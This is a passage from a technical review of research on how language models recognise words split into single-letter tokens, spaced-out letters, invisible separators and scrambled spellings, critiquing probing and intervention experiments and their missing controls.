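The same experiments show that a property a probe can detect may not affect the model's output. A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But removing the directions the probe used left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%.

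Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of this work in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they reproduced the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the relevant ones for two of the three properties. Without this control, both results would have looked like evidence that BERT used the property. They recommend that such experiments always include control tests.

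Yang and colleagues report no random-direction control. Their experiment would probably have passed one, but that would have been weak evidence. They removed just one direction at each position, from hidden states with more than 3,000 dimensions, and removing a random direction from a vector that large typically changes it very little. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed between 12 and 45 random directions, as controls for two more precise methods, BERT's accuracy fell by about 0.4 points at most. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, likewise found that removing a few random directions consistently made no difference, and they warn against relying on this comparison with so few.

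A more demanding control would change the hidden state by the same distance as removing the word does, but in an unrelated direction. Yang and colleagues don't report such a control either. Another control would remove the direction of a different word, such as "silver" at the letters of "gas". Word vectors often have something in common, so removing "gas" may also remove information unrelated to gas. If removing "silver" hurt the answers just as much, the original result wouldn't show that the model depended on having rebuilt the right word.

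Rozanova and colleagues also found a case where removal had almost no effect although it should have. In their task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and they constructed the examples so that the answer depended on exactly two features. Removing both features from one model's final representation changed its accuracy, initially 79.8%, by only 0.3 points. Removing the directions that a probe finds evidently doesn't always remove everything the model can use. This is another reason for caution about Llama's late layers, where the subtraction might have had no effect because it left enough of the word behind.

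### What the subtraction takes away

Yang and colleagues used input embeddings to find the words but output embeddings to remove them. In Gemma and Llama the input and output embeddings are identical, so the subtraction removed the direction that the lens had detected. In Qwen they are different vectors. If they are nearly orthogonal, as *Representational Capacity* found in other models with separate input and output embeddings, the subtraction would leave most of the detected signal in place.

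Accuracy fell in Qwen anyway. Its hidden states might represent the word in both directions, in which case the subtraction removed part of that representation. Alternatively, the subtraction might have caused more general damage. Measuring the recovery score after the subtraction and repeating the removal with input embeddings would help distinguish between these explanations.

*Representational Capacity* reports that nearly all the models whose token vectors overlap most use one shared set of embeddings. Removing one word's direction in Gemma and Llama might therefore also weaken the representation of other words.

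The printed formula is also exact only if w has length one. In general, the subtraction multiplies the part of h that lies along w by 1 − |w|². If w has length 0.5, three quarters of it remains. If w has length 2, the factor is −3, so the subtraction reverses the word's direction and makes it three times as strong. A formula that works for any length is

h ← h − (⟨h, w⟩ / |w|²) w

Embeddings don't generally have length one. *Traveling Words* (2023) gives an average length of 3.959 for a model with 768-dimensional vectors. At that length, the printed formula would reverse the word's component and make it almost 15 times as large. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that, early in the training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the lengths of both output embeddings and shared embeddings varied with how often a token occurs. The size of the error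 could therefore differ from word to word.

Repeating the operation at every layer would compound the error. If nothing else changed, a factor of −3 would become 9 after two layers and −27 after three. Accuracy would then fall most when the operation started at an early layer, even if the model had no particular need for the words there. Yang and colleagues may have rescaled the vectors to length one first, since they describe the operation as removing the word's contribution, which is what the corrected formula does. Their conclusions about starting layers depend a good deal on whether they did.

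### Blocking attention among a word's letters

The second intervention leaves the word's direction alone and interferes with the process that could build it. Yang and colleagues call attention between letters of the same canonical token in-group attention. Let A_jk be the score that determines how much position j draws on position k, before the network converts the scores into weights. For every pair of positions in the same token, they set

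A_jk ← −∞

which makes the corresponding weight zero. A letter can then no longer receive information directly from the other letters of its word. Positions in other words can still attend to every letter, so a model that reasons directly over separate letters should be able to continue doing so.

Blocking in-group attention from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy substantially on all four benchmarks, while blocking it only from a later layer had a much smaller effect. Starting earlier also blocks it in more layers, but the researchers ran another version that blocked it only in the first five layers and measured recovery throughout the network. The recovery score fell in all three models on all four benchmarks, even though the letters could attend to one another again from the sixth layer on.

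This fits the timing that Busigin and Pinter found in Llama 2, where the last position of a six-fragment word had received most of the necessary information by about the seventh layer. It also makes it less likely that context explains all of the recovery. If a model guessed "birds" entirely from "Cats chase small", stopping the letters of "birds" from sharing information would matter less. But the blocking affected every word at once, so it probably damaged the context too.

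A single example in the appendix avoids that problem. The model received the question "What is the capital of France?" in letter tokens, and the researchers blocked in-group attention only among the letters of "France". This lowered the probability of "Paris" from 99.98% to 18.1%, just above "Rome" at 16.9%, with "Berlin" next at 11.7%. Six other cities, including "Madrid" and "Toronto", were also among the ten most likely answers.

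The model evidently still understood that the question asked for a city, and probably a capital, but it had lost most of the information about which country. This would be expected if it has to combine the letters of "France" before it can use the name. "Paris" remained the most likely answer, which suggests that some information got through, either from the separate letters or from a general tendency to name Paris. This is only one question, but it shows a much more specific failure than a drop in average accuracy could.

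Blocking attention can still have unintended effects. The attention weights at each position must sum to one, so blocking a letter's attention to its own word shifts that attention to other words, which may bring in unrelated information. The printed formula also covers the case where j and k are the same position, which would stop a letter from attending to itself. Yang and colleagues could have checked for such effects by blocking attention from a word's letters to the same number of letters in the previous word. Busigin and Pinter's comparison of split words with ordinary two-word phrases served a similar purpose.

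Even a perfectly specific result wouldn't show that the model builds a whole word. Blocking in-group attention also prevents the model from forming "Fr" and "ance", and later layers might use such fragments without combining them at a single position. The subtraction experiment targets the direction of the whole word, but it lacks the controls needed to rule out that possibility.

A better test would be to put the missing information back. In a similar experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from BERT, supplied it again as explicit labels and retrained the later layers to use them. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech. For letter tokens, researchers could block attention between the letters of "France" and then copy the hidden state of the intact token "France" into the position of the last letter. If "Paris" returned to nearly 100%, they would know that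 a representation of the whole word is enough to repair the damage.

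## Spaces typed between the letters

Yang and colleagues changed the tokens without changing the text. Typing spaces between letters also changes the text. This gives the model different letter tokens and often hides the word boundaries, so a model that rebuilds "table" from t·a·b·l·e may not rebuild it from "t a b l e".

There is much less evidence about what happens inside the model when spaces separate the letters. Xiong and colleagues found that the hidden state at the end of a fully spaced word comes to resemble that of the intact word, but they didn't check whether it resembles those of other words just as much. In accuracy tests, some models read fully spaced text well, and text with only some of the spaces can be harder than fully spaced text.

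### "information" with two, four and ten spaces

A word of L letters has L − 1 gaps between them. Xiong and colleagues chose a percentage k and put spaces into ⌊(L − 1) · k/100⌋ randomly chosen gaps. "Information" has ten gaps, so 25% gives two spaces ("in for mation") and 100% gives ten. At 50% the formula gives five spaces, but their example, "in fo rm a tion", has four.

Xiong and colleagues ran the intact word and its spaced forms through Gemma-2-9B and calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last token in each layer. The similarity was low in layers 0 to 4, as expected, since the last token is "information" in one run and "␣n" in the other. It rose steeply in layers 5 to 12. From layer 13 on, the fully spaced form was closer to the intact word than the partly spaced forms were. They plot the similarities as curves without listing the values and don't say how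 many words the curves cover.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the rise to detokenization. The timing roughly fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most words become readable early in the same model when the text arrives in letter tokens. Xiong's team also connects the result to Gemma's skill at spelling, since it correctly spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words. But a model could spell words well without being able to identify them from their letters.

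### Why ten spaces might be easier than two

A model could find full spacing easier to read than partial spacing if its training data included spaced spellings. The word "information" has ten gaps between its letters. There is only one way to put a space in all ten but 210 ways to put spaces in just four, so any one partial spacing is likely to be much rarer.

Partial spacing also creates misleading pieces. "In for mation" begins with two common English words, and nothing in the first six characters suggests that they are part of a longer word. A fully spaced word contains few such pieces, because "a" and "I" are the only common one-letter words in English.

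The choice of last token might produce the same result without any familiarity. The fragment "tion" has its own associations, which may remain in the hidden state and move it away from "information". The letter "n" occurs in so many words that its embedding is only weakly associated with any one of them, so what attention brings from earlier letters might dominate the hidden state more easily.

Testing rare words would help distinguish these explanations, because full spacing should lose its advantage there if familiarity is the cause.

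### The comparisons that are missing

Two hidden states can have a high cosine similarity even if they represent different words. Suppose every hidden state in a layer has the same component of length 3, and each word adds its own component of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Two words might then have the hidden states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a similarity of 9/10. Even Busigin and Pinter's least successful splits had an average similarity to the intact word well above zero.

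Xiong and colleagues compared only different spacings of the same word. They didn't measure how close "i n f o r m a t i o n" comes to an unrelated word such as "education", or how close a string of random spaced letters comes to "information". Another useful control would be to scramble the letters but keep the final "n", as in "o i r f n t m a o i n". If that string were as close to "information" as the correctly spelled one is, the similarity would reflect the letters or the format rather than the word.

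The difference between full and partial spacing doesn't replace these controls, because the format itself could cause that difference. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that a word's form strongly affects the cosine similarity of its representations. Token positions also differ, since the model reads the intact word as one token and the fully spaced word as eleven. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) warns that when an edit changes the tokens, a difference in internal similarity can't be attributed entirely to a change in how the model represents the same content.

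Xiong and colleagues also didn't patch or ablate anything, so the experiment can't show whether later layers use the resemblance. Patchscopes could test whether the hidden state at the final "␣n" identifies "information" or merely resembles it.

In a further experiment with 1,000 words, the model had to make changes such as removing the "f" from "information". The probability of the correct first token was higher when the word had a space between every letter, with a median improvement of 143%. This suggests that spacing makes single letters easier to work with, which a model could do without recognising the word.

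### Accuracy on spaced-out text

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) tested models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best of four endings for a passage. One version of the benchmark puts the text in capital letters separated by spaces. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models with 8 billion parameters. BLT, the paper's new model, has no token vocabulary and reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

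| Model | Training text | Original | Capitals only | Spaced capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 trillion tokens | 79.1 | 72.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 16 trillion tokens | 80.7 | 76.5 | 61.3 |
| BLT | 1 trillion tokens | 80.6 | 77.3 | 57.9 |

Capital letters alone lower scores by only 3 to 6 points, so most of the loss comes from the spaces. BLT learned from the same data as the Llama 3 model in the first row but did 12 points better on spaced capitals. Tokenization therefore seems to account for part of the difficulty. But BLT still lost 23 points, so the altered text must be hard to read for other reasons too.

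Llama 3.1, which was trained on sixteen times as much text as BLT, did better. Its training text may have included more words with spaces between their letters, or it may be more capable in general. The scores are averages over tests with spaces in the passage, in the endings or in both, so they probably understate the loss on text that is spaced throughout.

Byte-level input alone does not enable a model to read spaced letters well. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), two byte-level models trained only on unaltered text scored 30.8% and 31.2% on the same kind of spaced capitals, where guessing would give 25%.

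Some newer models do far better on a different task. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They inserted spaces into 0% to 100% of the gaps between characters in words and numbers, in steps of 10 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their maximum accuracy throughout. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash did worst at intermediate levels and recovered as the share of gaps filled approached 100%.

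The procedure didn't change the spaces between words, so every gap in the fully spaced problems is a single space, as in "t h e c a t". The two models that did well had to find the word boundaries themselves. But the prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, so a model could have begun by writing the question out in normal words. The scores don't measure how much of the reading happened before the model wrote anything.

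Split numbers may also explain some of Gemini's trouble in the middle of the range. A space can turn 150 into "1 50", which looks like two numbers. With a space after every character, it becomes "1 5 0", which is easier to recognise as one number. Repeating the test with spaces only inside words would show whether the words cause any of the drop.

Results like these are hard to compare because researchers alter the text in different ways. If the original space counts as a character in the HellaSwag test, putting a space between all the characters leaves three spaces between words, which keeps the word boundaries visible. Tran (2026) notes in *perturber* that small differences in such procedures prevent direct comparison of robustness figures from different studies. His catalogue of standard alterations lists a space inside a word and invisible spaces between characters as separate tests.

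### When half-spaced text is worse than fully spaced text

Tong and colleagues' main experiments used long documents: contracts, proposed changes to computer code, and collections of 80 mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a document and a second copy with about a tenth of the lines missing, and the model had to list the missing lines. In another version, the second copy had extra lines. The researchers put spaces into both copies and scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model misses a line or lists a wrong one.

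On the missing-line task, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.0 Flash all did worst at intermediate levels of spacing and partly recovered at high levels. The effect was weaker for added lines. It was clearest there for Claude on the mathematics documents, where F1 fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then returned to about its original level.

Not every model followed this pattern. Grok-4.1-Fast mostly got worse as the spaces increased, and Qwen3-Plus gave irregular results. DeepSeek-V3 almost stopped working on fully spaced contracts, possibly because a content filter reacted to the unusual text. Differences between tokenizers may be partly responsible, but Tong and colleagues couldn't separate the tokenizers' effect from that of training data or architecture. *TokSuite* compared fourteen models that were identical except for their tokenizers and found that tokenizer design affected robustness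 to altered text more than model size did.

They propose that a model reads normal text as words, but reads fully spaced text as letters and recovers the meaning from them. In partially spaced text, some words are intact and others are in irregular pieces, so neither way of reading works well. This would also fit Xiong and colleagues' finding that a fully spaced word is closer to the intact word than a partially spaced one is.

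As a control, the researchers added an extra space or a tab only between words, and performance hardly changed. This result supports part of this account by showing that the damage comes from breaking words up, not from extra white space in general.

A second control is less convincing. The researchers put a space only after the first letter of each word, as in "t able", and varied the share of words they changed. On contracts and mathematics, the dip and recovery became much weaker, and they concluded that irregular spacing causes the problem, not the amount of spacing. But this method also changes the amount, since it adds at most one space to a word, while full spacing adds ten to "information". Gemini also didn't recover when every word had a space after its first letter, even though that pattern is regular. A space after every second letter would be a better test, because it is regular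 but breaks the word in many places.

The researchers also measured how varied the tokens in each document were, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the document's tokens that are token t. Adding a few spaces raises H, because common words break into many different pieces. Full spacing lowers it again, because only single letters and a few other characters remain. Tong and colleagues expected H to peak near the point where the models did worst. It peaked earlier, and they suggest that at the low point the models could no longer read by words but were not yet reading by letters. The measurement doesn't test that explanation directly. It also used GPT-4's tokenizer, so it is only approximate for other companies' models.

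The tasks are weak evidence of whether models recognise words. In the example prompt, the two copies have nearly the same spacing, so a model could match lines character by character without recognising any words. Scoring also required models to copy each line exactly, apart from capitals, and irregular spacing is harder to copy than a space after every letter. Tong and colleagues report, however, that most of the drop came from real failures to find the lines. They had no access to the models' hidden states, so the two ways of reading remain a hypothesis about behaviour.

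Work by Yang and colleagues is cited as evidence that models recover words from single letters, but their models read an unchanged string split into letter tokens, with no spaces typed between the letters.

### Invisible characters after every letter

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment covered so far that gave the same model both letter tokens and separated letters. The method adds an invisible character, instead of a space, after every visible one. Each invisible character is chosen at random from 256 variation selectors, codes that normally adjust how a symbol looks. "The" then becomes six tokens: three letters, each followed by an invisible character. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K.

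| Model | Normal tokens | Letter tokens | Letters with invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 10.0 |

Both models read letter tokens well, but this helped only partly when other characters separated the letters. DeepSeek-Reasoner did much better, with its score falling from 94.4% to 88.5%, and it still scored 70.6% with three invisible characters after each letter.

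Typed spaces are probably easier for a model to handle than invisible characters, because a tokenizer can combine a space with the next letter and add no tokens, while the invisible characters double the length. A space is also always the same character. In one test on Qwen3, accuracy was 67.1% when all the inserted invisible characters were identical and 2.2% when they came from the full set of 256. But repetition doesn't make every separator easy to ignore, since repeating an asterisk lowered accuracy about as much as using the full set of invisible characters.

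The length of the text also matters. Zhuo and colleagues added irrelevant background to the problems, which had almost no effect in normal text. But with one invisible character after every letter, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 43.4% with no background to 5.2% with the longest version. A model that can read one altered word may still fail on a long passage of them.

Qwen3 wrote out a clean version of the question, often with mistakes, in 67.3% of its answers to the altered problems, while Llama did so in 5%. Qwen3's score therefore depends partly on what it wrote before solving the problem. When given letter tokens, the models did not try to rewrite the question.

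Zhuo and colleagues also compared hidden states for normal and altered text in Qwen3. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 in most layers, and in a related model some attention heads attended mainly to the visible characters. They take these results as a sign that the network learns to filter out the noise. But they don't report the similarity between unrelated texts, so the 0.6 is hard to interpret, a weakness it shares with Xiong and colleagues' result.

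### What carries over from letter tokens

With or without typed spaces, the network's design means that attention has to combine the letters and that the complete spelling is available only at the last one.

A model is less likely to join letters as strongly when spaces separate them. An attention head or MLP that has learned to combine "b" with other letter tokens may not respond to "␣b" in the same way. A leading space also normally marks the start of a new word, so the model has to join letters across what look like word boundaries. Busigin and Pinter found that early attention affected the pieces of a split word far more than it affected two-word phrases, so early layers seem to do less joining across word boundaries than within words.

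Yang and colleagues' intervention on "France" might well give a similar result for "F r a n c e" in an otherwise normal question, because it is clear which letters belong together. Their results for whole questions are less likely to transfer to text with spaces between all the letters, because their letter-token input probably kept the word boundaries visible. For the same reason, their accuracy figures for letter tokens don't estimate accuracy on text with typed spaces.

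Reading t·a·b·l·e well suggests that a model has a general ability to join pieces, whereas it could read "t a b l e" well by remembering the spaced form.

An experiment could separate the effect of changing the tokens from the effect of hiding the word boundaries. Researchers would give the same model the same questions in three versions. The first would split the words into letter tokens, the second would have typed spaces between letters and wider gaps between words, and the third would have single spaces throughout. A difference between the first two versions would come mainly from the changed tokens, and a difference between the last two from the hidden boundaries. Blocking attention among the letters of each word would then show whether the model depends on joining them equally in all three versions.

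## Scrambled and misspelled words: recognition or guessing from context

People can usually read a sentence whose words have their middle letters scrambled, as in "poeple can raed tihs". This is known as typoglycemia, a name that spread with an internet text that wrongly credited the finding to Cambridge University. Psychologists have found that readers tolerate such scrambling, though it makes reading harder.

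Scrambled words help show whether a language model recognises a word from its letters or infers it from the sentence. Like split words, they usually break into unfamiliar tokens, but their letters also give less information about the original word. Researchers can separately vary how much they scramble a word and how much of the surrounding sentence they remove, to see which change makes the word harder for the model to identify.

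### GPT-4 and fully scrambled sentences

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, gave GPT-4 and other models of the time scrambled sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. In the hardest version, all the letters of a word could change places, so "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs".

In the first task, the model had to restore the original sentence. The researchers scored it by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

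recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

GPT-4 reduced the average distance to the original sentence from about 135 changes to 5.5, a recovery rate of 96%. GPT-3.5-turbo reached 78%, and Llama-2-70B's output was further from the original than the scrambled sentence was. When the first and last letters stayed in place, GPT-4 reached 97%, GPT-3.5-turbo 91% and Llama-2-70B 71%.

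In the second task, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a scrambled passage. To measure guessing, the researchers also replaced the passage's letters with random ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Normal passage | First and last letters kept | Fully scrambled | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.7 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 97.1 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 52.6 |
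| Llama-2-70B | 88.4 | 80.6 | 67.9 | 57.2 |

GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly without a readable passage. Its accuracy rose by 35.6 percentage points with a normal passage and by 31.2 points with a fully scrambled one. GPT-4 therefore kept 88% of the gain when the passage was scrambled, compared with 34% for Llama-2-70B.

GPT-4 must therefore have used the scrambled letters, but it could have combined them with context. Each word it identified would have made the neighbouring words easier to guess. The answer options were also in normal spelling, so a model asked who won the Masters only had to match "amRh" to "Rahm" rather than "Woods".

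Yu, Mao and colleagues later tested eight models in *Mind Scramble* (2024), and their results make the ability look less general. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Normal | Middle letters scrambled | All letters scrambled | Letters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 3.6 |
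| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 59.5 | 15.8 | 1.5 |

Reversing words hurt the models' performance most, even though it is a simple, regular change. If the models identified a word only from the set of letters in it, reversed and randomly scrambled words would be equally hard. Random scrambling often leaves a few letters in place or next to their old neighbours, and the models probably use these. Cao and colleagues' results also suggest that position matters. When they kept two letters of each word in place, models usually did best if these were the first and last, and the first letter helped more than the last.

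GPT-4o did much better when its only task was to restore reversed text, with 95.3% accuracy. So a model may be able to work out the words when asked and still fail to use them fully to solve a problem.

### Varying the letters and the sentence separately

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied both scrambling and context in the same experiment. They took sentences from Wikipedia-based reading tests and chose target words of at least ten letters that are normally single tokens. They scrambled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each target's inner letters. At 50%, for example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also kept 0% to 100% of the other words, in the same steps, and replaced the rest with underscores, which gave 25 combinations.

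For each combination, they used cosine similarity to compare the hidden state at the scrambled word's last token with that of the intact word. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Busigin and Pinter later based their canonicity score on the same comparison.

The amount of scrambling mattered far more than the amount of context. The similarity started low and rose through the layers. With 25% of the inner letters scrambled, it was nearly perfect by the last layer, but with all of them scrambled, it reached only about 0.5. The curves for different amounts of context almost overlapped, though lightly scrambled words did slightly worse when the whole sentence was missing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, context made almost no difference even to fully scrambled words.

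Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on the form of the word. Their study is the most direct evidence on the question, and the strongest part of it is the results without context, where underscores replace all the other words and the model has no sentence to guess from. But long words favour this conclusion. A twelve-letter word can usually be identified even when some of its letters are out of place, and light scrambling leaves large pieces intact. Context may matter more for short words.

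The measurement also excludes any help from later context, because these models process text from left to right and the hidden state at "relatinioshp" can't contain anything from the words after it. If the sentence continues "with the dictator", those words can help the model only at later positions, which Wang and colleagues did not examine.

To check that their similarity score reflects the model's behaviour, Wang and colleagues compared differently scrambled versions of the same word to see whether the version with the lower score also changed the model's predictions more. It did almost every time when the difference in scrambling was largest. But those comparisons are always between a fully scrambled word and the intact word, whose similarity is 1 and whose predictions are unchanged by definition. Only comparisons between two scrambled versions really test the score, and they don't report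 these separately.

They also found that the last token attended more to the word's own tokens as scrambling increased, and that certain attention heads accounted for much of this increase. However, scrambling splits a one-token target word into several tokens, so some of the increase could come from there being more tokens to attend to.

Older models did badly with misspelled words shown without context. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, tested BERT and two related models on single words with typos or repeated letters. In BERT, when a misspelling split a normally single-token word into entirely different tokens, its similarity to the correct spelling averaged 0.29, compared with 0.69 between correctly spelled words and "the". This comparison exaggerates the failure somewhat, because "the" is a single token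 like the correct word, while the misspelling is an average over several tokens. Still, misspellings that kept all the original tokens and only added extra ones had a similarity of 0.69 to the correct spelling, so keeping the original tokens clearly helped.

### Evidence for a larger role for context

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, argue that models also use the wider context to deal with typos. They had models name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and inserted random characters into important words of the definition, producing inputs such as "a youneg s5wan". They then looked for neurons that were more active with typos than with either the normal text or correctly spelled text split into as many tokens as the version with typos. The second control helps exclude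 neurons that respond only to words being split.

Such neurons were common in the middle layers of all the models. Tsuji and colleagues infer that these neurons use context to correct typos, because earlier research links the middle layers to processing the wider text. But a neuron's location is only indirect evidence of what it does, and the researchers didn't vary the context as Wang and colleagues did.

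Removing the neurons also reduced accuracy as much on normal text as on text with typos. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 100% to 84% on normal definitions and from 86% to 73% on definitions with one typo. The neurons therefore seem to have a more general role in processing words.

A model can also answer correctly without recognising the damaged word. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged parts of questions and passages, sometimes by shuffling the letters inside words. They then copied hidden states from the model's run on the undamaged text into its run on the damaged text. In early layers, this affected the answer most at the damaged positions. In later layers, the effect moved to undamaged positions and finally to the position where the model predicts its answer. Those positions could have received the recognised word from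 the damaged ones, or they could have compensated for a word that the model never recognised. Checking the damaged word's last position as well would help distinguish these cases.

### Two words that become one string

The letters of some scrambled words fit more than one word, so the original can't be identified from the letters alone. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) studied these words by putting each word's inner letters in alphabetical order, so that all scrambled versions with the same first and last letters become one string. "Form" and "from" both become "form", because each starts with f, ends with m and has o and r in between.

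Suppose a reader sees this sorted string s in a sentence c. The odds that the original word was "from" and not "form" are

P(from | s, c) / P(form | s, c) = [P(s | from) / P(s | form)] × [P(from | c) / P(form | c)]

The first ratio on the right compares how likely each word is to produce the observed letters. Sorting turns both words into "form", so this ratio is 1, leaving only the second, which depends on the sentence. "I am originally ___ New York" strongly favours "from", while "I have just signed the ___" favours "form". Without a sentence, the best strategy is to always choose "from", the more common word, which would get every "form" wrong.

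If the letters are in their normal order, the first ratio determines the answer. Unless someone makes a mistake, "from" is never written as "form", so the ratio is zero whatever the sentence suggests.

Sperduti and Moreo counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Sorting each word's inner letters made 1,372 words identical to at least one other, about 0.12% of the distinct words. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, raised this to 13,904, or 1.27%. They conclude that collisions are relatively rare.

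That is true of the vocabulary but not always of running text. Multiplying the number of these words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences in a corpus of about 100 million words when only the inner letters are sorted, or roughly one word in forty. When all letters are sorted, collisions affect 35.7 million occurrences, or more than one word in three. Many of the words involved are very common, such as "who" and "how", which collide with each other, and "with", which collides with the much rarer "whit".

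To test whether context can distinguish these words, the researchers hid each one and checked which of the possible originals BERT gave the highest probability. BERT chose correctly 96.6% of the time for words that collide after inner sorting and 97.0% for those that collide after full sorting. It was right for 99.7% of sentences containing "form", even though "from" is far more common, so a preference for common words can't explain all of its accuracy. BERT did much worse when both words fit similar sentences, getting only 39.1% right when the word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre".

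These scores show how much information ordinary sentences contain, not how a model reads scrambled text. The rest of each sentence was spelled normally, and BERT could use the words on both sides of the gap. If every word is scrambled, the context is also less reliable.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch, on normal Wikipedia text, on text with the inner letters sorted, and on text with all letters sorted. They averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With four times as much training, the inner-letter model rose to 0.709 and the all-letter model stayed at 0.694. The normal-text model had no extra training, so its lead over the inner-letter model might be larger if it had.

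The small losses are not very surprising, because sorting gives each word the same altered spelling every time, and a model can learn that spelling as it would any other word. The researchers also left words of fewer than four letters unchanged in training, which prevented collisions such as "who" and "how". As they point out, the result therefore has little to do with an ability to work out the original word from scrambled letters.

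### What this means for words with their letters in order

A word split into letters, such as t·a·b·l·e, gives a model more information than most scrambled words do, because the letters and their order identify it completely, even without context. Wang and colleagues found that context added little even when letters were out of place, so it probably does little to help models recognize long split words. Context could still help a model recognize the word sooner, or make up for letters it has failed to combine.

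Typing a space between all the letters of a sentence can hide the boundaries between words. For example, "n o w h e r e" could be "nowhere" or "now here", and only context can show which is meant. The same is true of a scrambled word that could be "form" or "from". A model may therefore rely partly on context to read whole sentences in this format well, even if it joins the letters of each word perfectly.

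Tests on isolated words suggest that context only partly explains how models recognize split or misspelled words. Kaplan and colleagues recovered such words almost as often without the preceding text as with it, and Busigin and Pinter found that models join the fragments of words presented alone. But most of those fragments were longer than one letter. Yang and colleagues used single-letter tokens, but in complete questions, so their recovery scores may include words that the models partly guessed from context.

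Researchers could separate recognition from guessing by using a list of random words in random order as a control. They would split every word into letter tokens and check whether it becomes readable at its last letter, then repeat the test with the same words in ordinary sentences. The difference in recovery would measure how much the sentences contribute. The list should include rare words, because a model could guess many common ones from their first few letters. If typed spaces separate the letters, the gaps between words should be wider, so that a failure to find word boundaries isn't mistaken for a failure to recognise the words.

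## How models learn which letters their tokens contain

To rebuild "table" from t·a·b·l·e, a model must connect five letter tokens with a word that almost always appears as a single token. That token's ID number doesn't encode its spelling, so the model has to learn the connection from text. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) uses the term "spelling miracle" for the ability of large enough models to spell almost perfectly without receiving the letters inside their tokens.

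*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to explain how models learn which letters their tokens contain. Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text and traced part of the letter knowledge to the way tokenizers cut words, and part to spelling patterns, meaning and grammar. But knowing that "table" contains a "b" is not the same as recognising "table" when its letters arrive one by one, and there is little evidence connecting the two abilities.

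### Spelling tokens from their embeddings

A token's spelling doesn't depend on context, so researchers first looked for it in the embeddings. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) built a probe to spell a token from its embedding alone. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens correctly for RoBERTa-Large, a model similar to BERT, 32.9% for GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% for the Arabic model AraBERT. It spelled none correctly when given random vectors instead of embeddings.

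Related words account for some of this success. If the probe has learned to spell "dog", it can guess "dogs" because the two embeddings are similar. Itzhak and Levy therefore removed each test token's closest neighbours, and all words with the same base form, from the training set. The scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and 19.5%. Many of the errors were close, such as "Redd" for "Reed" and "breach" for "break", so the embeddings contain more letter information than the exact-match scores reflect.

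Itzhak and Levy also taught a new set of embeddings to spell before training RoBERTa-Large with them. By step 1,000 of about 16,000, the model predicted words no better than one that started from random embeddings. They suggest that models learn as much spelling as they need on their own. However, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding letter information to embeddings improved models of several sizes, even on benchmarks with no obvious connection to spelling. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Itzhak and Levy supplied the spelling only at the start, and later training could overwrite it.

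### The same word in different pieces

In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) used a simpler test. For each letter, they trained a probe to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. They report an average F1 score of 93.7 for GPT-J, against about 48 for random embeddings. Sato and Sasano argue that 93.7 is the score for "z" alone. The breakdown by letter supports them, because GPT-J's best scores were around 93 or 94 and its scores for vowels were between 83 and 86, which means the average must be lower than 93.7. Even the vowel scores are far above chance, though.

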